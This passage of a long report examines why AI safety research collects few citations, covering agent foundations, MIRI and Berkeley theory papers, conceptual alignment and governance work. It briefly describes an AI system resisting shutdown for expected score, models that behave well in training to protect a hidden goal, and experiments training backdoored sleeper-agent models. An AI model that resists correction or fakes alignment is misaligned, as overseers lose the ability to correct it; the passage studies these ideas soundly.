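| India | 11.7 | 11.4 | 3% more |

Indian academics who moved into adversarial machine learning gained almost no extra citations on average, although Indian output has grown so fast that many of the papers have had little time to collect them. In the United States, the advantage extends beyond the most famous papers. Without the articles in the worldwide top 10%, American work on adversarial machine learning averages about 13 citations, compared with 10.5 for American AI articles. In absolute terms, that gain is much smaller than a new student would expect from the famous papers.

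Each of these averages pools six years of papers, so none can show whether returns have fallen. A better test would compare the median number of citations that papers from 2020 and papers from 2024 received within two years of publication. If the later median were lower, a student starting on jailbreaks now should heavily discount the citation counts of the 2023 papers.

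## Agent foundations and conceptual alignment

Robustness papers have readers in both machine learning and security, and they give other researchers attacks to test against. Theoretical work about future AI systems rarely has either advantage. *Agent foundations* is mathematical and philosophical work on the nature of idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents. *Conceptual alignment* is work that defines and argues about alignment problems without reporting experiments. People who say that safety research goes uncited often mean these topics, which ETO's averages largely leave out. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong post's conference count were on agent foundations.

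### Three papers from one institute

Much of the work on agent foundations comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda covers how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics, how it should make decisions, and how people could correct an advanced system whose designers made mistakes.

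In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though a system with goals normally has reasons to resist. Suppose a system that maximises its expected score gets 10 points for doing its normal job and 5 for shutting down after someone presses a button (invented figures). It will stop anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down scores 15 instead, it will try to get the button pressed.

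One fix is to add points to the score for shutting down, so that the system expects 10 points either way. It then has no incentive to interfere with the button or to keep it working, so it might let the button break if repairs took any effort. The team examined several proposals of this kind and concluded that none met all their requirements.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner who accepts some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, which no real reasoner can manage. The team defined a standard for sensible guesses by imagining a market:

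1. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement.
2. The prices change each day as the reasoner proves more statements.
3. Traders buy and sell, using any strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly.
4. The prices meet the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

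Suppose the market kept selling shares in claims that various far-off digits of π are 7 for 50 cents each. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold these shares would make about 40 cents on each, on average. Prices that meet the standard must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to calculate the digits. The team also gave an algorithm that produces such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

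Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for making decisions when someone else can predict them. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, an open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Causal decision theory, a leading view among philosophers, recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them and your choice can't change what's in them. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both boxes average $11,000 and people who take only the closed box average $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that you should choose as though you were settling what your decision procedure does everywhere it operates, including in the predictor's model of you, and so should take only the closed box.

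### Where the papers appeared

None of the three papers first appeared in a form that a hiring committee would immediately recognise as a major publication. According to DBLP, a computer science bibliography, *Corrigibility* was a paper at an AI and ethics workshop at the 2015 AAAI conference. *Functional Decision Theory* was a preprint, as was *Logical Induction*, which the team also deposited with an online series of reports on computational complexity.

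Later versions of the work appeared in more conventional academic venues. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a short account of logical induction in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on reasoning and knowledge. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious journals in the subject. They wrote that the theory had grown out of "(largely unpublished) dialogue between a number of collaborators".

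This history splits the citations among several versions. Someone who uses logical induction can cite the preprint, the complexity report or the TARK paper, and a database that fails to merge them will show three small counts. Even with all versions combined, none of the three MIRI papers comes close to the 11,403 citations of Carlini and Wagner's robustness paper. A more exact figure would mean little without the database and the date, since so many of the papers' readers write preprints and forum posts.

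Andrew Critch co-authored *Logical Induction*, but an evaluator who relied on his Rankless profile would learn almost nothing about his work on agent foundations. The profile, *Andrew Critch*, is built from OpenAlex data and lists 63 indexed citations for 11 papers, with 28 of the citations from research in management science and operations research. It does not name *Logical Induction*, although it leaves several of the 11 papers untitled.

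### What is normal in logic and decision theory

Mathematicians and philosophers publish less than machine-learning researchers and cite fewer papers, so a few dozen or a few hundred citations may be a poor result in machine learning but a good one in mathematics or philosophy.

Critch's Rankless profile illustrates how the standing of a citation count depends on the field. It lists him in the top 10% for computational mathematics, where it credits him with 14 citations, but not for artificial intelligence, where it credits him with 25.

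A logician who published *Logical Induction* might look respectable on field-normalised impact when applying to a mathematics department, but would look weak to a computer science department that compared them with language model researchers. Philosophers would be at a further disadvantage in Scopus and Web of Science, which cover the humanities poorly.

But hardly any of the MIRI authors faced this choice. Nearly all of them worked at MIRI, which is funded by donations and doesn't award tenure, and Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, was at a research institute in Oxford. Their low citation counts did them little harm in the academic job market because most were not in it. Low counts could harm students who would like to work on the same problems and expect to need a university job afterwards, but citation databases would not show if these students decided not to start.

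### Theory written for machine-learning researchers

An academic group at Berkeley was working on closely related questions at the same time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) described a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it while helping.

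The paper, published at NeurIPS, builds on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone perform a task and infers the reward behind the behaviour. The Berkeley group proved that a person who performs the task as well as possible is not always the best teacher. For instance, someone showing a new assistant round a kitchen might open cupboards that they would leave shut if they were cooking alone. The group also reduced the game to a standard kind of planning problem with hidden information and derived an approximate algorithm for it.

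The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* took up nearly the same question as *Corrigibility*, whether a machine would let a person switch it off. They found that a machine that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to allow it, because the person's decision to use the switch is evidence about what they want. But the Berkeley group wrote for different readers than MIRI's researchers did. The Berkeley papers used the vocabulary and mathematics of reinforcement learning, and gave machine-learning researchers something they could implement or extend.

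"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" has had more citations than any of the three MIRI papers, though the size of its lead depends on the database. Style is only part of the reason. Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, two of the four people who wrote the Berkeley paper, had each written one of the two most influential early papers on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng. The same paper by a doctoral student without such advisers might have found fewer readers.

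The first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, did well in the academic job market. Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast about AI risk research and introduced him as a graduating doctoral student about to join MIT as an assistant professor. The interview covered three of his papers, all on making AI systems pursue what people intend. This is one case, and his three advisers were among the best-known people in the field, but it shows that theoretical alignment research does not rule out a good academic post.

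### Two lists of problems

Conceptual alignment also has a contrast between a famous paper and a less cited one. Both are mainly arguments, and both set out problems for others to solve.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents and uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or cover up a mess so it no longer sees anything to clean. It might need supervision that people are too busy to provide, try dangerous experiments while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained.

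A review of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published under the same title on a personal website, lists 3,661 Google Scholar citations for the paper but does not date the count, so the figure needs rechecking. The reviewer complained that the paper presented many of its problems as open and gave limited guidance on practical solutions. This probably increased its citations, since researchers who solved one of the problems had an obvious paper to cite.

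Three years later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts a model until it does well on the training objective. They asked what happens if the model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for actions that achieve some goal. They called this mesa-optimisation, and pointed out that the model's goal could differ from the training objective. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans use contraception. In the worst case, a model with a different goal could behave well during training to keep its developers from changing it.

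The later paper shaped how many alignment researchers talk, but it has only a small fraction of the earlier one's citations. Age explains part of the difference, but not most of it. In October 2026 the papers are about ten and seven years old, so if both had gained citations at the same yearly rate, the later one would have about 70% as many.

The papers' subjects explain more of the difference in citations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covered safe exploration and unfamiliar data, which other researchers were already studying, so they could cite it as a reason for their work. It also discussed robots that knock things over, which were easy to build and test. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) described models that behave well in training in order to protect a goal of their own. Nobody could point to such a model at the time, so experimenters had little to test.

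The 2016 team also had a clear idea of its readers. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper on Google's research site as a collaboration between scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He wrote that earlier discussion had been mostly "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground safety concerns in real machine-learning research. The authors' affiliations made the paper a respectable one for cautious academics to cite. It has since become a convenient reference for the claim that AI safety is a problem, which thousands of introductions need to make.

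### The number of people who could cite the work

The simplest explanation for low citation counts is that few researchers work on anything close enough to cite these papers. Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) provides the best evidence on this. It uses a map of science from CSET, their research centre at Georgetown, that groups papers by which ones cite each other. A topic appears on the map only if enough papers on it are linked by citations.

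They began with keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (research on machines that learn their objectives from people). They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, and kept 13 after reading titles. They then read random samples of titles and abstracts and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

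Toner and Acharya also noticed a cluster on AI risks and the future of AI. It did not meet their criteria because less than half of its papers counted as AI research, but they described it in an appendix. The table shows the combined totals of the clusters for each topic. For the last column, each cluster's size is multiplied by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant, an estimate with a margin of about ten percentage points.

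| Topic | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |
| AI risks and futures | 1 | 1,268 | 500 |

The figure for reward learning is a range because the brief gives two different estimates for two of its clusters. For the cluster that includes inverse reinforcement learning, the estimates are 81% and 56%. At either end of the range, reward learning had at least five times as many relevant papers as AI risks and futures, and robustness had about eleven times as many.

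If 5% of the papers on a topic cited a given work, a robustness paper would collect about 280 citations and a paper on AI risk about 25, even if their authors were equally good and equally well known among colleagues. This supports the explanation that small audiences lead to low citation counts, and it fits the success of the Berkeley group, which works on reward learning.

Agent foundations is probably in a worse position than the table suggests. The keywords included "corrigibility", "AI alignment" and "superintelligence", yet none of the 13 shortlisted clusters was about the theory of agents. The literature may have been too small to form a cluster, or its papers on decision theory may have been grouped with philosophy papers in a cluster that failed the requirement that half the papers be AI research. Either way, a machine-learning researcher browsing the map would not have come across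 this literature.

Three of the four most cited works on AI risks and futures were books. Ray Kurzweil's popular *The Singularity Is Near* was by far the most cited, followed by the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. A newcomer writing papers about AI risk was therefore competing for attention with bestselling books. In the robustness clusters, the two most cited works were research papers on adversarial examples, and one of them had more than 6,000 citations.

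But a paper from a small field can still get many citations from outside it. If all 1,268 papers in the cluster had cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they would account for only about a third of its 3,661 citations. The cluster has surely grown since 2022, but most of the people who cite the paper probably still work on something else. Toner and Acharya described it as an attempt by AI researchers to turn philosophical concerns into technical problems that their colleagues could work on. If that is why so many people cite it, authors in a small field can get more citations by writing for a larger audience, although some problems would lose what made them important if they were reframed this way.

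Toner and Acharya also raised the possibility that the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems. They did not test this, but it is the kind of effect we would expect if citations influence which safety topics researchers choose. A student who compared a cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, with the literature on corrigibility would have had a strong reason to work on adversarial examples, even if no one penalised safety research.

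### Slow recognition

New ideas may also take longer to attract citations. The strongest evidence for this comes from outside AI. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles published in 2001 across all scientific disciplines in Web of Science. They counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were less closely related. About 11% of the articles made at least one new combination. They classed the top 1% by this measure as highly novel, and tracked citations to the articles for up to 15 years.

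Highly novel articles were more likely than ordinary ones to be among the 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited over roughly the first three years. Their results also varied more, and they tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) than their later success would suggest. An evaluator who looked only at recent citations and journal names would therefore have undervalued them.

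The finding plausibly applies to agent foundations. *Logical Induction* combined mathematical logic with the theory of trading, which is the kind of combination the study covers. *Risks from Learned Optimization* may be gaining recognition late, because experimenters have since found ways to study parts of its argument. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to behave well until they saw a trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Experiments like this give machine-learning researchers a new reason to cite the 2019 paper.

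Slow recognition becomes a weaker explanation for the MIRI papers' citation counts each year. *Corrigibility* is 11 years old, so if it resembles the articles from 2001, the period in which highly novel articles fall behind should have ended long ago. The study also describes averages, and even if highly novel articles were twice as likely as others to reach the top 1%, 98% of them would not. A candidate who tells a committee that the field has not yet caught up with their work may be right, but most of those who could say the same will never be highly cited.

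The measure also relies on the journals in a reference list, but many alignment papers cite preprints, conference papers and forum posts instead. Anyone applying it to this literature would have to adapt it first.

### Publishing on forums

Much of the discussion of these ideas takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to it, and adds little to anyone's citation count. Hubinger and colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a preprint and on both forums at the same time. A reader who found the argument useful could write a post that linked to the forum version, and citation databases would not record the post as a citation.

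Citation counts can miss even academics' criticism in this way. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill, then at Oxford, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. A colleague had suggested this as a quick way to understand why academic decision theorists and the forum's community disagreed. MacAskill warned that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper and lacked references. It is one of the most detailed responses to the theory from an academic philosopher, and it would have counted as a citation if he had published it in a journal.

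Researchers have given several reasons for publishing on forums, including speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel "we can't be standing around writing". In a 2023 post described in the same article, David Krueger listed the reasons he heard from safety researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

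These reasons describe people who had not tried to publish in the usual places, often because their jobs did not require it, and none is a complaint about rejection. For them, a low citation count mostly results from a choice. It becomes a problem if they later apply to a university, or if an academic who needs publications more than they do has to collaborate with them.

Anthropic's interpretability team provides a partial test of whether the format itself reduces citations. The team publishes its Transformer Circuits articles, on the inner workings of language models, on its own website. It also posted a few as preprints, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) appeared only on the website, without peer review. Interpretability researchers still cite both often. In the data on generative AI papers discussed earlier, the 62 Anthropic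 papers in the dataset averaged 131 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, although the Anthropic average covers much more than the Transformer Circuits series.

So people will cite work that never went through a conference. The comparison doesn't show that an unknown person could do the same on a forum, because the Anthropic team had access to a company's models, a famous employer and a large audience. The articles also had many potential citers, because interpretability is a large topic at the main conferences. They are easy to cite, with a list of authors, a date and a ready-made reference at the end.

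Forum posts can also attract citations by giving other researchers a method, as the much-cited robustness papers did. In 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong user described the logit lens, a technique that uses a language model's final output step to read the unfinished predictions in its earlier layers. Interpretability researchers regularly cite the post because they use the technique or improve on it. A post that clarifies a concept gives other researchers less to use.

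A database may still miss all of this. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic when the researchers assembled their sample, so an evaluator using it would have found nothing by some of the most cited people in the subject. To measure how much credit forum posts lose, an evaluator could search the reference lists of conference papers for links to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, then compare the most cited posts with papers on similar topics from the same year. If the posts had many citations, the main problem would be that databases fail to count them, but if they had few, forum authors would be losing readers as well as credit.

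### Whether the low counts are deserved

The explanations so far assume that the work is better than its citation counts suggest. A critic could reply that researchers ignore it because its claims lack evidence, or because its authors talk mainly to each other.

A dispute in decision theory illustrates the first complaint. In one case from MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory, you must choose between two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor who is almost never wrong has put a bomb in it if she expected you to choose the right. You know from her note that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, because people whose procedure is to choose it almost always avoid both the bomb and the $100 charge. MacAskill considered this absurd, since you would knowingly be choosing to die. Defenders answer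 that a decision procedure should be judged by how well it does across all the situations it faces, and that the situation with the bomb almost never arises.

Disagreement alone is a poor explanation for low citation counts, because philosophers often cite a theory with strange consequences more, as the target of their objections. One commenter under *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a later attack on functional decision theory, claimed that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work in industry and accept some version of the theory. Whether or not this is true, citation databases would not record that kind of agreement.

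In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess three recent MIRI papers anonymously. Open Philanthropy was not convinced that the research had made much progress or would do much to reduce the risks of advanced AI, though it still gave MIRI $500,000. The reviewers had read the papers, so a lack of citations can't explain their doubts. Their reviews are the best evidence that low citation counts partly reflect what informed readers thought of the work.

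In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) welcomed the reviews as a valuable record and answered them at length. Soares and Fallenstein defended MIRI's approach more broadly in its research agenda, comparing the approach to the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. No such machine could be built, but his description showed what practical programs would have to approximate. On this view, a theory of ideal reasoning can be valuable long before anyone can use it, and reviewers are wrong to judge it by what it does for present systems.

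The argument is reasonable, but it could be used to defend any theory that might be useful in the future, including the many that never are. Shannon's work also had an obvious application, since people were already trying to build chess programs. The reviewers mostly doubted whether MIRI's idealised problems would matter in the same way, and the agenda could not settle that by analogy.

The complaint about insularity is better supported for alignment forums than for safety research in general. Transformer reported that researchers in language processing were frustrated with newcomers to interpretability who ignored the main conferences and reinvented existing methods. Krueger thought that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to conclude that its users were confident and ignorant. The article's examples of unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong include the idea that AIs might base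 decisions on what other imagined AIs would do, which is close to the subject of functional decision theory. Researchers who don't cite a neighbouring field can expect few citations from it.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 73.5% of conference collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety researchers, but the figure for ethics researchers was almost as high, at 68.2%. The study measured only co-authorship and left out preprints and forums, so it can't show how isolated agent foundations is. A close community doesn't necessarily lower its members' citation counts, because people who read each other's work tend to cite it. The counts suffer mainly if the community is small or writes its responses as posts.

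The evaluators changed their minds about some of the work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed *Logical Induction* very positively. The paper was then about a year old, too new for its citation count to be very informative. A reader who understood the paper helped change the funder's decision, but a committee with hundreds of applications and nobody who works on logic is less likely to have such a reader.

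## AI governance research

AI governance researchers study the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people develop and use AI. Many of their readers work in ministries, parliaments and think tanks, and rarely write the journal articles that citation databases cover. ETO's averages leave out most public-policy research, and only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong post's conference count concerned policy and governance. Neither source therefore provides much evidence about how governance researchers fare.

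These researchers also belong to disciplines that judge people differently, so a record that looks strong to one department can look weak to another. American law professors usually write long articles alone, in reviews edited by law students, and their colleagues pay attention to which school's review accepted the article. Political scientists need articles in peer-reviewed journals or a book from a university press. Philosophers can build a career on a few articles in very selective journals. Public policy schools hire from several disciplines and are more likely to value advice to governments. Computer scientists publish more often, mainly at conferences, and expect higher citation counts.

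### Five publications and their counts

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how attackers could use AI against computer systems, physical targets and politics. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, OpenAI, a Washington think tank and a digital rights group. They released it as a joint report and a preprint rather than in a journal.

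*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), also a preprint, proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models, reporting requirements for developers, and ways to enforce the standards. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, two lawyers from a private firm, academics at Toronto and Harvard, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that began at Oxford.

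*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a four-page paper in *Science*, argued that governments and companies should prepare for dangerous AI before it arrives. Most of its 25 authors were professors at universities including Montreal, Toronto, Tsinghua and Berkeley.

None of these appeared in law or political science journals. To show how the same circle of researchers does there, the table adds one article about AI from each discipline, each with an author who also signed *Malicious Use* or *Frontier AI Regulation*. The law article, Noam Kolt's "Algorithmic Black Swans", argues that lawmakers should prepare for rare but catastrophic harms from AI. The political science article, "Engines of power" by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, compares AI's effect on armed forces with that of electricity. Other articles would also qualify, so these two are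 only examples.

| Publication | Venue | Authors | Citations, database and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malicious Use* (2018) | Joint report and preprint | 26, from universities, think tanks and OpenAI | 778, database not named, June 2026 |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Preprint | 24, from non-profits, companies, a law firm and universities | to be looked up |
| *Managing extreme AI risks* (2024) | *Science* | 25, mostly from universities | 232, Scopus, May 2026 |
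| "Algorithmic Black Swans" (2024) | *Washington University Law Review* | 1, from the University of Toronto | to be looked up |
| "Engines of power" (2023) | *European Journal of International Security* | 2, from George Washington University and Google DeepMind | 9 "indexed" citations, Rankless, May 2026 |

Google Scholar is the best place to look up the two missing counts because it has wider coverage. The figure of 778 comes from a page about Brundage and colleagues on the website of UPDF, a maker of document-reading software, and needs checking at its source.

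The citation counts in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they come from different databases. If the coverage differences Martín-Martín and colleagues measured in 2019 still held, 232 citations in Scopus would correspond to roughly 335 in Google Scholar for a computer science paper and 510 for a social science paper. Rankless counts only some citations, so the 9 for "Engines of power" is probably far below its Google Scholar count.

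Team size also matters under fractional counting, which divides a paper's citations among its authors. *Malicious Use* would give each author about 30 of its 778 citations, and the *Science* paper about 9 of its 232. A law professor who wrote an article alone and collected 30 citations would do as well as a *Malicious Use* author. Google Scholar profiles, though, give every author the full count.

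### Who loses when computer scientists read raw counts

Field-normalised citation impact can rank two candidates in the opposite order from raw citation counts. In an invented example, a political scientist's article on AI treaties has 40 citations, and comparable articles in political science average 4. A computer scientist's paper on labelling AI-generated text has 100 citations, and comparable papers in computer science average 20. The political scientist scores 40 ÷ 4 = 10 and the computer scientist 100 ÷ 20 = 5. A computer science committee that compares the raw counts prefers the computer scientist.

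The political scientist loses here, and so would a lawyer or philosopher with a similar record. Normalisation wouldn't help if the database classified the treaty article as computer science, where it would score only 2. Each citation also changes a normalised score more in fields with low averages. Ten more citations would raise the political scientist's score by 2.5 but the computer scientist's by only 0.5.

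Differences in citation rates between fields matter most for people whose work crosses departments, such as a lawyer applying for an AI policy post at an institute run by computer scientists, who might judge the lawyer's citation count by the standards of their own field. A law faculty comparing the lawyer with other lawyers has no reason to make that mistake, though it might be too impressed by a computer scientist's hundreds of citations.

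Dafoe's publication record looks different depending on which database a committee checks. He was a professor at Yale before 2016, working on peace between great powers and the causes of war, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He later founded GovAI and now directs work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The *Allan Dafoe* page on CSAuthors, a website that lists computer scientists' publications, mostly contains preprints and work from computer science venues, and has nothing between 2006 and 2017, which covers his time at Yale. Rankless' *Allan Dafoe*, in a copy from August 2025, counts 44 papers with about 1,500 indexed citations, and places 21 of them in sociology and political science. A computer science committee that relied on CSAuthors would miss the research he built his career on.

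### Whether an AI topic attracts citations in other fields

The broadest evidence suggests that the topic does not hold governance researchers back, since articles about AI tend to get more citations than other articles in the same discipline. For Science Editor, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors, the independent researcher Amin Erfanmanesh collected 44,640 publications from 2023 and 2024 in Web of Science with a term such as "AI", "LLM" or "ChatGPT" in the title. Their median field-normalised impact was 2.2, so the typical publication had more than twice the average number of citations for its subject, type and year.

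This is a strong result for a median, because the typical paper in most fields scores below 1. Erfanmanesh also compared each publication with others in the same journal and year, and the median was 1.9, so the advantage doesn't come just from AI papers getting into better journals.

The sample is much wider than governance research, however. A study of students who use ChatGPT for their essays counts as much as an article on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. The sample also includes editorials and letters, which can score highly with only a few citations because the measure compares each publication with others of the same type and field. If the average editorial in a field had 0.5 citations (an invented figure), an editorial on ChatGPT with 3 would score 6. Also, 2023 and 2024 were the two years after ChatGPT came out, when almost everyone writing about AI needed something recent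 to cite.

Median impact was above 1 in 231 of the 246 research areas, and it was 6.1 in philosophy. Erfanmanesh's text gives no figure for law or political science, which could be among the 15 exceptions but probably are not.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage is older than ChatGPT. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, measured how often papers in other sciences cite AI research and how many citations those papers collected over five years, so the papers must date from about 2021 or earlier. Papers that drew on AI research generally had more citations, but the gain varied greatly between fields. Their measure probably picks up people who use AI methods more than people who write about regulating AI.

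Dafoe's publications allow a small comparison inside political science. In Rankless's copy from May 2026, three articles that he co-authored and that came out in 2023 have very different counts:

| Article | Subject | Indexed citations |
|---|---|---|
| "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference" | Statistical methods | 56 |
| "Engines of power" | AI and military power | 9 |
| "Leader age and international conflict" | Causes of war | 3 |

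The AI article was cited more than the one on a traditional topic and much less than the one on methods. The methods article appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science*, a leading political science journal, and researchers can use its advice whatever they study. TruthfulQA and the robustness papers had a similar advantage over theory. Three articles by one person are weak evidence, but there is no sign in them that writing about AI reduced his citations.

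All this evidence concerns AI in general. An article on preventing catastrophic misuse of advanced AI might get fewer citations than one on ChatGPT in law schools. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of article within the same journals.

### What policy documents cite

Governance research is meant to influence governments, and citation counts miss most of that influence. When an official puts an idea from a report into a bill, the bill usually doesn't cite the report.

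Overton, a commercial database, tries to fill part of this gap by collecting policy documents and recording what they cite. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed its contents as of June 2025. It held 17.5 million documents, and only 7.7% of them cited any research. The share depends heavily on who publishes the document:

| Source of the document | Share of Overton's documents | Documents that cite research |
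|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, such as non-governmental organisations | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Policy documents on health, the environment and the economy cite research most often. Those on politics and law rarely do, so governance researchers are writing for officials who seldom cite anyone's research. According to Overton's own summary of earlier studies, policy documents cite fewer than 6% of research papers, so a governance researcher with no policy citations is in the same position as most academics.

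Overton may also miss citations to work in the formats that governance researchers prefer. Its software reads the references in a document and searches for each one in Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers for publications. Preprints such as *Malicious Use* and *Frontier AI Regulation* have identifiers from a different agency, DataCite, and many American law reviews don't register their articles at all. If a ministry's report cites both the *Science* paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*, Overton should find the first citation but could easily miss the second. When staff at the United Nations University used Overton to trace citations to their own publications, they also searched by identifier, a method that doesn't work for a report that has none.

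Overton counts think tanks as policy sources, so it may file a GovAI or Center for a New American Security report as a policy document. If a government paper cited that report, Overton would then record a citation between two policy documents, not a citation to research. In politics and law, documents are more likely to cite other policy documents than research, so a report may reach officials better than an article would. But a count of an academic's "policy citations to research" could leave out citations to the report.

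The same weakness affects studies built on Overton. In *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024) report that AI policy documents mainly cite research from journals with a high impact factor, such as *Nature* and *Science*. Officials may well prefer these journals, but Overton also finds articles in them most easily. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) found that intergovernmental organisations had cited 4.2% of the papers in *Science* since 2015, compared with 0.71% of all papers. Bengio and colleagues had already posted their paper as a preprint in October 2023, and publishing it in *Science* gave it a much better chance of showing up in Overton, whatever effect it had on officials.

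Researchers can also trace indirect links, where a policy document cites an article that cites an earlier paper. *A study of four types of citation pathways* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI, with more than 1.6 million links to research. It separates direct from indirect influence and notes where one reinforces the other. Information Matters' *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?* (2025) summarises the study's worked example, the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Counting indirect links would give theoretical or technical work credit that it doesn't get from direct counts. But Asatani and colleagues found that 93.3% of all papers since 2015 connect to an intergovernmental document if the chain can be long enough, so an indirect link can't be used to tell influential papers from ordinary ones unless the chain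 is very short.

### The difficulty of attributing policy influence

A sceptical committee member could reasonably object that nobody can tell which research changed a policy, so credit for influence would go to whoever claims it most confidently. *Frontier AI Regulation* illustrates the problem. Its abstract on OpenAI's page introduces "what we term 'frontier AI' models". Four months later the British government hosted an international summit about the risks of "frontier AI", and in 2025 California passed a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both the term and the reporting duties are in the paper, but that does not show that the paper influenced the summit or the law.

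The paper may have caused some of this, but its authors had other ways to reach governments. Several worked for companies already talking to officials. Jade Leung, one of the authors, moved from OpenAI to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in the autumn of 2023. She could have brought the ideas with her even if the paper had never existed. Politicians were also already worried about ChatGPT and might have passed similar rules under another name.

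Asatani and colleagues offer statistical evidence that personal standing matters. In climate modelling, they identified 258 scientists who together produced 30% of the work that intergovernmental organisations cited. They paired 2,450 papers by these scientists with papers by others on nearly identical subjects. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the papers by the influential group and 28.1% of the others. Asatani and colleagues suggested that close relationships with policymakers explain the gap, and 97 of the 258 had helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The papers were matched by subject but not by quality, so the influential scientists may also have written better ones. Either way, policy citations partly measure who the author is, as academic citations do.

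Influence is less concentrated in AI than in climate modelling. About 3.5% of authors in data science and AI produced 30% of the cited work, compared with 0.62% in climate modelling. This is mildly encouraging for newcomers to AI governance, although data science and AI covers far more than governance, and the gap may close as the field matures.

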